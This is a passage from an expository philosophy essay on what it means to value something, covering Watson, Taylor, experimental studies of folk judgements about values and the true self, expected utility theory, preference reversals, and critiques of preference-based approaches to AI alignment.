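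This avoids the regress, because a judgement about what is worth doing isn't a further desire that needs approval. It also matches the order in which people often think. The parent first asks how she ought to treat her child, and only afterwards, if at all, what she ought to want.

Watson's account has trouble with people whose conduct is better than their judgement. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned all his life that slaves are property. He helps Jim to escape, decides on reflection that this was wrong, and still can't bring himself to turn Jim in. Kauppinen follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in thinking that Huck's desire to help is more than a strong inclination. It fits with how he sees Jim, what he feels about him and what else he wants, and he even apologises to Jim. His belief that he ought to turn Jim in is more abstract and has few connections to the rest of his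 mind. If they are right, Huck values Jim as a person, and Watson has put this value in the wrong system. Watson could reply that Huck would judge differently if he reasoned better, but then Huck's values would depend on what an improved Huck would think rather than on what he actually judges in a calm moment.

Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people sometimes embrace a course of action wholeheartedly without judging it to be the best one. For example, someone might give up a safe career for a hopeless love affair and have no regrets, even though they would advise anyone else against it.

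In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways people judge their desires, which he calls weak and strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, a person sets a desire aside only because something else is more attractive or because she can't have both. A diner choosing between two desserts evaluates them weakly, and the conflict disappears if the waiter brings both. In strong evaluation, a person rejects a desire as unworthy, and she needs words like "petty", "cowardly" or "noble" to say why. Someone who resists an urge to humiliate a rival because it would be spiteful would reject it even if it didn't conflict with anything else she wanted to do.

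Second-order desires don't capture this difference. Two smokers might both wish to be rid of the craving, one because cigarettes have become expensive and the other because she finds it demeaning to depend on them. Their first-order and second-order desires are the same, but a large price cut would resolve only the first smoker's complaint. Taylor's distinction captures something about the second smoker that most people would mention if asked about her values.

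Taylor's account leaves out too much to describe valuing in general. A retired man may spend most of his time on his allotment and be miserable for a week after a late frost. He doesn't think that people without gardens live less worthily, and he wouldn't think less of himself if his knees forced him to stop. We would still say that he values gardening. Perhaps Taylor has described the narrower notion of something being among a person's values. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* similarly distinguishes three ways of understanding valuing and proposes that only one, "thick valuing", constitutes and expresses a person's practical identity.

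### Two men named George

Philosophers reached these accounts mostly by asking themselves what they would say about a case. In *The ordinary concept of valuing* (2009), Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder asked other people, and the results didn't fit the accounts well. Kauppinen responded to an earlier manuscript of the paper.

In the manuscript's first study, one group read about a man called George who lives among racists and shares their opinion that he ought to put his own race first. But he also has desires that pull him towards treating everyone equally, and he feels guilty when he favours his own race. He wishes he could get rid of the egalitarian desires. A second group read about a different George, who believes in racial equality but has desires that pull him towards discrimination. He feels guilty when he helps people of other races at the expense of his own, and he wishes he could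 get rid of the racist desires.

The accounts of Frankfurt, Watson and Lewis all seem to imply that neither George values what he feels pulled towards, because each condemns the pull and wants to be free of it. Taylor's account implies the same if each George also thinks of the pull as shameful. But respondents said, on average, that the first George values racial equality and that the second does not value racial discrimination.

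Knobe and Roedder also used a story about Susan, who grew up in a religious family, became an atheist at college, and now thinks that sex before marriage is acceptable. She wants to sleep with her fiancé but feels guilty about it, and she wants to be rid of the guilt. The researchers gave this story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Mormons thought that abstaining was good and tended to say that Susan values it, while the park-goers thought that abstaining was morally neutral and tended to say that she doesn't. Both groups read the same description of Susan's psychology, so the description can't explain why they disagreed.

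Knobe and Roedder began with the hypothesis that valuing is a cluster concept, meaning that several features count towards whether someone values a thing, but none is necessary or sufficient. The psychological features are believing that the thing is good, having a motive to promote it, feeling guilty about failing to promote it, and wanting to want it. They then added a feature that isn't psychological, which is that the thing really is good.

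| Person and object | Believes it is right or good | Wants it | Feels guilty about acting against it | Wants to want it | Respondents' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First George, racial equality | No | Yes | Yes | No | Values it |
| Second George, racial discrimination | No | Yes | Yes | No | Doesn't value it |
| Susan, abstaining before marriage | No | No | Yes | No | Mormons: values it. Park-goers: doesn't |

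On this theory, respondents add up the features that are present and say "values" if the total is high enough. The two Georges have the same psychological features, so the difference in respondents' answers comes from goodness. Knobe and Roedder are cautious about how important goodness is, and Kauppinen describes it as something like a tie-breaker.

The case of Susan suggests that goodness would have to do more than break ties. Let *g*, *w* and *m* be the weights of guilt, wanting and moral goodness, and let *t* be the total needed for valuing. For the Mormons, Susan's case includes guilt and goodness, so *g* + *m* must be at least *t*. The second George's case includes wanting and guilt, but respondents say that he doesn't value discrimination, so *w* + *g* must be less than *t*. Therefore *m* is greater than *w*, so goodness counts for more than the person's own desire. Weights of 2 for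 guilt, 2 for goodness and 1 for each of the other features, with a threshold of 4, would reproduce every answer in the table. The argument assumes that Mormons and the people who read about George use the same weights, and that guilt is equally strong in each story, so it shows only what the simplest version of the theory requires.

### Charity or a moral criterion

Kauppinen accepts that people are more likely to say that someone values a thing if they value it themselves, but he denies that goodness is part of the concept of valuing. He holds that "George values equality" is made true only by a fact about George's mind. On his account, respondents' own moral views influence an earlier step, when they try to understand what George is like.

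His explanation relies on the principle of charity, which says that we make sense of other people by treating them as mostly reasonable and decent by our own standards. The stories about George are short and describe a man in conflict with himself, so readers have to fill in the rest. They picture the first George as someone like Huck, who has met people of other races, sympathised with them, and begun to doubt what he was taught. They therefore take his guilt as a sign of how his views are changing. It is hard to think of experiences that would gradually convince the second George that equality is wrong, so readers treat his guilt as a glitch and assume that his friendships, his plans and the way he votes support his belief in equality. With these details added, the two Georges are no longer psychologically alike, and in both men the attitudes in favour of equality have more support from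 the rest of the mind.

Kauppinen suggests testing whether people interpret George charitably by asking the same respondents whether he probably feels bad when he sees a person of any race in serious pain, whether he probably wants friends who share his interests regardless of race, and whether he probably has doubts about his moral beliefs or his guilt. If they do interpret him charitably, they should tend to agree with such statements about both Georges, and those who agree should be more likely to say that George values equality. Kauppinen would prefer long interviews, because different readers may imagine different details that no fixed list would include.

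Another way to defend a purely psychological concept of valuing is to say that respondents know what George values but avoid saying so when they disapprove, because talk of someone's "values" may suggest approval. Kauppinen doubts that this explains the results, because a speaker can cancel such a suggestion. He thinks the difference in answers would remain even if the researchers first reminded everyone that Hitler really did value terrible things.

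His charitable explanation is convincing for the first George, but it has two weak points. One is that part of the argument about the second George depends on how odd his guilt is. In the version that Newman and colleagues print, the man is called Jim and guilt isn't mentioned. He feels a pull in one direction, sometimes acts on it, and wishes that he didn't. People still tend to say that Jim values equality when he is pulled towards it, and that he doesn't value discrimination when he is pulled towards that. Charity could still explain these answers, but the explanation can't rely on his guilt making no sense.

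Susan is the more serious difficulty. Her moral belief, her desire and her wish to be rid of the guilt all favour sex before marriage. A reader who wanted to make her coherent would dismiss the guilt as left over from childhood, and Kauppinen thinks the park-goers did this. He supposes the Mormons imagined a Susan who is at heart disgusted by promiscuity and whose worldly opinions come from her friends and professors. In a footnote he admits that this may take some wishful thinking. It may take so much that charity is hard to distinguish from letting one's own morals decide the answer. But the Mormons may have been drawing on experience, having known women who went through exactly this and later returned to the church.

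Similar disputes have arisen about other everyday concepts. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why moral judgements affect folk psychology. One is that people's basic ability to understand minds doesn't involve morality, but something else interferes with it. The other, which he prefers, is that moral considerations are part of how that ability works.

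### The self underneath

Many people think that a person has a "true self", which her behaviour may or may not express. Philosophers have often identified this self with her considered judgements, and some novelists have identified it with the passions she shows when she stops reflecting. Experiments suggest that ordinary people don't consistently identify it with either.

Newman and colleagues report an earlier study in which some participants read about a man who feels strong distaste towards gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desires sex with other men but concludes on reflection that it is wrong. The researchers asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would say yes in both cases, and if they identified it with passion, they would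 say no in both. Instead, the answers tended to follow participants' own moral views. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the condemning one was not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite.

Newman and colleagues propose that this explains the results about valuing. People say that someone values a thing to the extent that his attitude towards it belongs to his true self, and they assume that the true self is good. So they think Jim's attraction to equality comes from his true self, and that his attraction to discrimination comes from something else that interferes with it.

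To test this, they reused earlier researchers' stories and also measured participants' beliefs about the person's true self. If the proposal is right, changing the morality of the story should change the true-self ratings, and those ratings should account for the difference in what people say Jim values. They found this pattern for valuing, and also for judgements about happiness, weakness of will, and praise and blame. This analysis can't establish causation by itself, because the same people gave both answers and may have treated "it is part of his true self" and "he values it" as much the same claim. So in a fifth experiment they manipulated beliefs about the true self directly and measured the effect on the other judgements. They conclude that the beliefs cause the differences.

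The part of this account about the true self has held up well. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman recruited 803 Americans online and repeated two studies by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe. Participants read about someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behaviour changes, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected that person's true self. They judged that morally good changes reflected it more than bad ones did. When participants had to choose between the true self and a more superficial self, the kind of change accounted for about 20% of the variation in their answers that other factors didn't explain, compared with 39% in the original study.

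When changes had a political meaning, people rated those towards their own political views as more reflective of the true self. This effect was much larger than before, at 35% compared with 4%. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, judged the replication successful. One reviewer pointed out that participants had stated their politics before reading the stories, which might have encouraged them to answer consistently, but he didn't think this was a serious worry. Participants weren't asked what the people in the stories valued, so the replication supports only the first half of the explanation, that moral judgement affects ideas about the true self.

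It is less clear that these experiments settle the dispute with Kauppinen, who ends his reply by saying that the attitudes that count are those more deeply anchored in a person's true self. If the true self is whatever is best connected to the rest of a person's mind, he can accept all the findings. He could say that people assume the well-connected attitudes are the good ones, and that more information could prove them wrong. But if people count an attitude as part of the true self partly because it is good, the moral criterion remains, as part of the concept of the true self rather than the concept of values.

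A better test would describe the people in the stories so fully that little was left to imagine. Susan's story could run to a hundred pages and include her diaries, her arguments with her mother and how she feels a year after the wedding. If the Mormons and the park-goers then agreed about what she values, Kauppinen's explanation would look right. If they agreed about every detail of her psychology but still disagreed about her values, that would be strong evidence that their concept of valuing has a moral criterion.

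### Measuring values without taking sides

A neutral measure of someone's values would give the same result whatever the moral views of the person applying it. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that psychologists often study values by asking people to rate how important certain statements are to them. This method seems neutral because the researcher only records the ratings, but it relies on people being able to judge explicitly what they value, and Huck can't. He would give racial equality the lowest possible rating, and so would the first George, although most people who heard their stories would say that both of them value it.

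If goodness is a criterion for valuing, no neutral measure can match the everyday concept. A Mormon and a park-goer could agree on every measurement of Susan's beliefs, desires and guilt and still use the word "values" differently, without either of them misunderstanding her. Researchers could drop the moral criterion and measure only the psychological features. This would be an explication in Carnap's sense and might be very useful, but they would have to remember that their results can differ from what people ordinarily mean. Or they could report each feature separately instead of combining them into one score, and let readers decide whether Susan values abstinence.

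Kauppinen thinks a neutral measure is possible in principle, and that the danger is having too little information. Someone who rates a stranger's values from a one-page description will fill the gaps with his own morality. The remedy is to replace guesses with evidence, such as how George reacts to people in pain and whether he doubts his beliefs. Ratings by a liberal and a conservative should converge as evidence accumulates, which a researcher could check. Averaging the ratings of many judges wouldn't remove the bias if the judges all shared the same morality.

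If people use "values" for whatever belongs to the true self, researchers measuring values have to determine which attitudes belong to it. They could do this neutrally if an attitude belongs when it is well connected to the person's other attitudes, although they would still have to decide how many connections are enough. They couldn't do it neutrally if the true self is only what observers approve of. Psychologists could then predict what liberals and conservatives will each say a man values, but it would make no sense to ask which group is right.

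Even someone who leaves morality out has to decide what kind of psychological fact to measure. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) describe Barak, who was once an attentive partner to Abby. He tried to resolve tensions, shared in her successes and disappointments, and took her needs seriously when he made decisions. Then he becomes severely depressed and does almost none of this, but he still says, sincerely, that he values their partnership.

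On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, to value something is to have enough of the dispositions that go with valuing it, including dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways. Barak has lost nearly all of them, so he no longer values the partnership. On the layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects. Barak may still have that state, and his sincere statement is evidence that he does.

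Barak's dispositions might all return if a drug cured his depression, so one might reply that he still has them and the illness merely hides them. Jahn and Beck answer by distinguishing the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from the disposition to give weight to them when not depressed. Barak has lost the first and may have kept the second. Someone who holds the surface-account has to decide which disposition matters for valuing, and Jahn and Beck admit that this is open to dispute.

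They argue that the choice between the two accounts matters for behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent or mistaken. They say most work in the field tacitly assumes that people's real values lie beneath their behaviour. An economist who shares this assumption will treat Barak's neglect of Abby as a distortion and try to correct for it, whereas on the surface-account his neglect is part of the evidence about what he values now.

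## Preference and utility

Economists usually describe what people want by their preferences, or how they rank options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. A dieter may choose cake over fruit and like it more, yet judge that the fruit would be better. The mathematics of preference uses only a ranking, so it does not distinguish between these meanings.

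A utility function represents someone's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. Utility functions are the most widely used exact model of everyday wanting, and many researchers also treat them as a model of valuing.

### From a ranking to numbers

A man choosing where to spend the first week of July might rank four possibilities: Iceland, then his sister's house, then camping, then staying at home. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do 1,000, 3, 2 and 1. We can't tell from the ranking whether he prefers Iceland to his sister's house by a little or by a lot.

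In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers by including lotteries among the options. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. They assumed that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries A and B, he prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
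2. Transitivity. If he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then he likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity. If he prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which he is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C.
4. Independence. If he prefers A to B, he also prefers any chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that both lotteries otherwise give the same thing.

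They proved that anyone who satisfies all four has a utility function *u* with a useful property. He prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where the expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The standard gamble measures these utilities. A researcher gives the best outcome, Iceland, a utility of 1 and the worst, staying at home, a utility of 0. She offers the man a choice between a week at his sister's for certain and a ticket that sends him to Iceland with probability *p* and otherwise leaves him at home. At *p* = 0.9 he takes the ticket, and at *p* = 0.5 he goes to his sister's. If he is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the utility of the week at his sister's is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives camping a utility of 0.4.

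These answers imply others that the researcher can check. Suppose a coin toss decides between his sister's house and camping. He is indifferent between his sister's house and a ticket with a 0.7 chance of Iceland, and between camping and a ticket with a 0.4 chance. By independence, he can swap each outcome for its ticket, which turns the coin toss into a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of Iceland. So he should prefer the toss to a ticket with a 0.5 chance of Iceland, but not to one with a 0.6 chance. The general proof works similarly. Continuity lets us replace every outcome with a chance of the best one, independence lets us add up the chances, and the other two axioms let us rank the options by their totals.

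The resulting numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying them all by 100 and adding 50 gives 50 for staying at home, 90 for camping, 120 for his sister's and 150 for Iceland, and these represent his preferences equally well. His sister's house is 1.75 times as good as camping on the original scale but only 1.33 times as good on the new one, so these ratios are meaningless. It is meaningful to say that his sister's house lies halfway between camping and Iceland, because this is true on both scales. The numbers also can't be used to compare one person with another. If his wife's utility for the week at his sister's is 0.3, it doesn't follow that she would enjoy it less than he would.

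Even for one person, the number reflects his attitude to uncertainty as well as how much he wants something. A man who hates uncertainty might insist on at least a 0.85 chance of Iceland before giving up a guaranteed week at his sister's. His utility for the week would then be 0.85, although he might look forward to it no more than the first man does.

### Having utilities, or only fitting them

Later theorems also derive degrees of belief from preferences. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, if a person's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, they fit exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If these functions were the person's beliefs and desires, researchers could define both concepts by what people prefer, without relying on folk psychology.

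Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent who can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities need not actually have the corresponding beliefs and desires. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose choices maximise his expected utility, gets a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe what he believes and wants.

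A follower of Lewis might object that this story makes no sense, because a state that never moves Holmes to endanger Adler isn't a desire to endanger her. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a claim about the nature of desire that isn't in the theorem. In any case, Lewis's recipe doesn't support defining desire by preference alone, because the platitudes connect beliefs and desires with fear, anger, memory and perception as well as choice. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. If we inferred their beliefs from that preference alone, we might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

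Real people also break the axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people would rather have 3,000 for certain than a 0.8 chance of 4,000, but would rather have a 0.2 chance of 4,000 than a 0.25 chance of 3,000. The second pair of options divides every chance in the first by four, so independence requires people to choose the same way in both. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function over the prizes fits both.

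Meacham and Weisberg also note that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One could explain this by saying that they get special satisfaction from a large percentage discount. But Meacham and Weisberg object that if a modeller counts every impulse and habit as part of utility, then utility is merely what remains of preference after belief is taken out, and it is no discovery that people maximise it.

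Utility may be an explication in Carnap's sense, which can depart from the everyday concept of desire if it is useful enough. Meacham and Weisberg accept that utility is simple and exact, but they object that people whose preferences break the axioms have no utilities at all by this definition, so it doesn't apply to most of the people whom the everyday concept describes. A defender could settle for utilities that fit people's preferences approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, are just as abstract and fit better, though they acknowledge that some economists dispute this.

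The philosopher Lyle Zynda raises a further difficulty in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Even if someone satisfies every axiom, we can also represent her with degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, unless we simply assume that she maximises expected utility. Suppose she is 0.5 confident that a coin will land heads and 0.5 confident that it will land tails. We could replace each number with its square, 0.25, so that the two no longer add up to 1. If she then weights each outcome by the square root of her confidence, she will make exactly the same choices as before.

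The same trick works for utilities. We can square the holiday utilities, so that Iceland stays at 1, his sister's house gets 0.49 and camping gets 0.16. If we also assume that the man maximises the expected value of their square roots, his choices don't change, but his sister's house is no longer halfway between camping and Iceland. The utilities are therefore unique only if we already know what rule he uses to combine them with probabilities.

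According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concludes that only what all the representations share is real. It may be a fact that she is more confident of rain than of snow, but not that she is more confident by 0.5. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, which takes up Zynda's example, examines when two such representations are different ways of saying the same thing. If they always are, the numbers add much less to everyday talk than they seemed to. We could still say that a rattle in the drawer made the smoker more confident of finding her packet, but not that it changed her confidence less than silence would have.

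### The smoker as a single ranking

Suppose a smoker craves a cigarette but judges, on reflection, that abstaining would be better. If we record her craving as a preference for smoking, we can give smoking a utility of 1 and abstaining a utility of 0, the same numbers we would give a contented smoker. If we record her judgement instead, the numbers are reversed and the description omits her craving. A single ranking of the two options can represent her craving or her judgement, but not the conflict between them.

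A natural fix is to include her own future desires in the outcomes. She can then rank all four combinations of having or not having a craving and having or not having a cigarette. The table gives plausible rankings for her, for the contented smoker, and for Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to know what craving is like without taking the drug (here, nicotine).

| Outcome | Contented smoker | Unwilling smoker | Frankfurt's doctor |
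|---|---|---|---|
| Craves and smokes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Craves and abstains | 4th | 3rd | 1st |
| No craving, smokes | 2nd | 4th | 4th |
| No craving, abstains | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

This ranking is an improvement because it distinguishes the two smokers. They agree about what to do given a craving, but only the unwilling one would pay for a treatment that removed both the craving and the habit. The ranking also separates the doctor's wish to want the drug from any desire to take it.

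However, she might ask a friend to hide the packet. She would then crave a cigarette without being able to smoke, which she ranks below craving one and smoking it, so by her ranking she shouldn't ask. We could suppose that being deprived tonight will weaken later cravings, and include those in the outcomes. Or we could give her one ranking in the morning, when she asks her friend to hide the packet, and another in the evening, when she wants it back. But then she has two utility functions, and the theory gives us no way to decide which represents what she values. This also treats the conflict as a disagreement between different times, although she can feel torn at a single moment, while she is holding the lighter.

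The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used preferences about preferences to explain weakness of will within expected utility theory. On his account, a dieter who gives in to a craving prefers the treat but would rather not prefer it. Meacham and Weisberg object that this makes her impossible to criticise, because she does the best she can with the preferences she has, and lacking better ones is like lacking money. The smoker in the table also gets the best outcome open to her once the craving has arrived. A formal model could describe her as unlucky, but she thinks she is doing something wrong.

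### Options that resist a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither. Completeness then requires her to be indifferent, so the two options must have equal utility.

The small-improvement argument, which philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have made well known, tests whether she is indifferent. She would certainly prefer moving to the richer country with an extra £500 a year to moving without it. If she were indifferent between staying and moving without the extra money, transitivity would require her to prefer moving with it to staying. But she might be just as torn as before, in which case she was never indifferent. She has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap,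 where she prefers neither option and doesn't rank them equally.

One reply is that one country really is better for her and she doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two closed boxes is heavier won't be helped by adding a gram to one of them. This reply must be right about many hard choices, since few people know what exile will be like. It is less convincing for someone who has lived in both countries for ten years and still can't rank them. Another reply is that she has to either stay or move, and whatever she does reveals her preference. But if she stays, it doesn't follow that she would have paid even £1 to avoid moving.

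A modeller can allow for gaps in preferences by giving each option several numbers instead of one. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, moving scores 2 and 8, and moving with the extra £500 scores 2 and 8.1. If she prefers an option only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one, she will prefer the extra money and still have no preference between moving and staying. This fits the example exactly, but it doesn't settle whether she should move or stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that utility functions can represent human preferences only approximately.

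Sometimes people refuse to make a comparison at all. In experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two boys instead, they thought better of him if he took his time. Participants seem to have objected to the act of weighing a life against money.

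A parent may well say that she wouldn't accept any risk to her daughter's life for money, however small the risk. Yet she may drive her daughter across town to save £10 on shoes, and driving carries a small risk of a fatal crash. Giving her daughter's life infinitely more weight than money would violate continuity, and it would imply that she shouldn't make the trip. If the weight is finite, she would accept a risk she could see for some sum of money. Her conduct is easier to understand if she has a principle against trading her daughter's safety for money and doesn't see the drive as such a trade.

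### When choices and prices disagree

Even when people do compare two options, the answer can depend on how a researcher asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- The long shot gives a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

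In their first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Expected utility theory implies that a person should ask more for the bet he chose. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

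In the second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people for the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In the third, they tested 14 students individually, had them make each decision three times, and let them play the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions of responses Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Experiment | People analysed | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
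|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% of safe choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's statistical tests rule out carelessness as the whole explanation for the reversals, since carelessness would produce errors in both directions at similar rates. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. Students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their ratings were about as high when they later reversed as when they were consistent. The result for buying prices is weaker evidence against utility theory. Paying for a bet changes how much someone can win or lose, so a suitably curved utility function allows some reversals.

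Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows how a reversal could cost someone money. The student chose the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. If he stood by all his answers, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about this kind of trap. The other two insisted that their original answers expressed what they really felt.

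The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), varying the method and the incentives to see whether the effect would disappear. Collins and James (2015) report that it persisted, and that Cox and Grether later made reversals less common. Grether and Plott found that paying people according to their decisions strengthened the effect, though later work has questioned the measure behind that finding. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too, including for bets that lose money on average.

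People who reverse may still have transitive preferences, though Meacham and Weisberg cite the effect as evidence that they don't. The student preferred the safe bet to the long shot, but he priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at only 400. His preferences are circular if we assume that his prices reveal the same preferences as his choices. But if he would have taken 450 points in cash over the long shot, then 550 was too high a price, and his choices could be transitive.

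Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference reversal* that preference reversals happen mostly because people overprice long shots. A price is an amount of money, so people give more weight to the amounts to be won when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. Students told Lichtenstein and Slovic something similar. One said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding.

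If this is right, the students may not have had a settled preference for the researchers to measure. Psychologists call a preference constructed when people work it out on being asked, by a method that depends on the question. Early thermometers disagreed too, but physicists found a type whose readings agreed well enough to rely on. Nobody has an equally good reason to trust choices over prices as a measure of preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic still avoid calling the students irrational, since rough methods save effort and few people meet an experimenter who wants to exploit them. And a reversal between two bets of nearly equal value doesn't show that people construct all their preferences, since hardly anyone would value a bicycle above their eyesight, whether they were choosing between the two or pricing them.

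### Preferences in place of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even stable preferences represent values poorly. They criticize a common approach to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In this approach, researchers collect people's preferences and train a system to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why.

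Suppose two shopkeepers both prefer charging customers the right price to overcharging them. One values honesty and the other is afraid of being caught. They rank the two options the same way whenever a customer might notice, but differently when nobody could find out. A ranking of all possible situations would include this difference, but nobody has such a ranking. We need to know the shopkeepers' reasons to predict what each would do in a new situation.

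One could include a person's reasons in a utility function by scoring each option for honesty, profit and so on, and making utility depend on the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a good start but doesn't go far enough. Helpfulness, for instance, can't be scored from the act alone, because one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act got them closer to it. Combining the scores into a single total also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides, possibly with some options still unranked. This model would describe the would-be emigrant better than a utility function does, but it would take far more evidence to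 fit, because the same decision could come from many combinations of values and weights.

Many economists would reply that they use utility functions only to summarise preferences, as an average summarises incomes, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone has such a function in her head. This is a good defence of much economic work, such as forecasting the effect of a cigarette tax. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, whereas a list of all someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new options.

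But someone who defends utility by saying that it only summarises preferences can't then assume that higher utility means a person gets more of what she values. Jahn and Beck criticise economists who try to correct people's choices in the light of their real values. These economists need a claim about psychology or about what is good for people, and a summary of choices provides neither. Anyone who calls an AI system aligned with human values because people preferred its answers needs such a claim too.

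Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how often alignment researchers explain what they mean by values. They started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 later ones that cited them, and kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% treated values as preferences, and 9% based them on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%.

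The readers gave the same answer 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Cohen's kappa for this question was only 0.22, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. They acknowledge that some questions were hard to reduce to two answers. The exact percentage of papers that define value is therefore uncertain, but the result is lopsided enough that most papers in this sample probably left it undefined.

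All four starting papers deal with training AI systems on human judgements or preferences, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The 82% may therefore not hold for alignment research in general, and the search stopped at 2024. Some researchers were also more careful than the totals suggest. Smart and colleagues quote one of the starting papers, in which Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the people hired to label the model's answers and the researchers themselves, and explicitly not with any broader notion of human values.

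## Whether valuing is believing something to be good

A smoker who is asked why she values her health may answer that health is good. This suggests a simple account, on which to value something is to believe that it is good. If the account were right, it would simplify the exact models. Decision theorists describe a person with degrees of belief and utilities, and the utilities are harder to measure. They could replace the utilities with more degrees of belief, so that how much the smoker values her health would be her confidence that health is good.

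Watson's view that people value what they calmly judge to be worthwhile is similar, and Huckleberry Finn is a problem for both views. David Lewis found a different kind of problem, which arises even when a person is perfectly rational and her feelings never conflict with her judgement.

### The desire-as-belief thesis

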